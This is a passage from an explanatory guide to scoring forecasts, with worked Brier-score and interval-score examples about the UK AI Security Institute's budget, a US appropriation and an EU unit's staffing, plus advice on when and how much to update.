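
Suppose the British budget does not exceed £100 million, the American appropriation exceeds $20 million, and the European unit has more than 50 staff. The first column of probabilities comes from the table of outcomes, and the second comes from a hypothetical optimistic forecaster.

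| Question | Forecast | Brier score | Optimist | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK above £100 million? No | 38% | 0.144 | 90% | 0.810 |
| US above $20 million? Yes | 45% | 0.303 | 90% | 0.010 |
| EU unit above 50 staff? Yes | 58% | 0.176 | 90% | 0.010 |
| Average | | 0.208 | | 0.277 |

The optimist was on the right side of 50 per cent twice but still scored worse than the cautious forecaster, because confident mistakes raise a Brier score sharply. The cautious forecaster was right about Britain and the EU but leaned the wrong way on the United States.

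Three questions are far too few to measure skill. If a forecaster's 38 per cent estimates are perfectly accurate, they will beat someone who always answers 50 per cent by an average of only (0.38 − 0.5)², or 0.014 a question. Luck moves the difference by about 0.12 on each question, so it would take roughly 250 independent questions to distinguish the two with 95 per cent confidence. Far fewer questions are needed when forecasts are near 0 or 100 per cent. The 5 per cent forecast that UK AISI will report 200 technical staff by the end of 2027 is therefore a useful test, as are the many smaller dates on the watch list. One accident could affect several of these questions at once, so 20 of them may provide much less information than 20 independent ones.

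Ranges need a different score. Over many forecasts, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside an 80 per cent range, but a forecaster could pass that test by making most ranges far too wide. The interval score penalises this by adding the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so a lower score is better.

If the British budget is £100 million, the range of £73 million to £165 million scores 92, while a range of £90 million to £120 million scores 30. If the budget falls to £60 million, the wide range scores 92 + 10 × 13 = 222, and the narrow one scores 30 + 10 × 30 = 330. The narrow range is better only for a forecaster with good reason to rule out a reversal.

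### When to update

A forecaster should update the forecast on the dates and at the thresholds chosen in advance, and also after any event that makes one row of the table of outcomes much more or less likely, such as the publication of a breakdown of the £120 million.

Forecasters should usually revise their forecasts less than they feel inclined to after alarming news. If a serious incident happened in January 2027, the chance that a shock brings UK AISI a large budget increase would rise only from 17 to 30 per cent, because Britain might still spend the money elsewhere. Once the probabilities of the other outcomes are scaled down to match, the chance of a budget above £100 million would rise from 38 to 48 per cent.

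Every version of a forecast needs a date and a short reason, and the forecaster should never overwrite the original. Averaging the Brier score over all the days a question was open removes the reward for waiting. Suppose someone forecasts 38 per cent for 600 days and moves to 95 per cent for the last 30, once the answer is nearly public. If the answer is yes, the final forecast alone scores 0.0025, but the average is 0.37. The average is fairer, because a minister or a job-seeker would have needed the forecast during the first 600 days.
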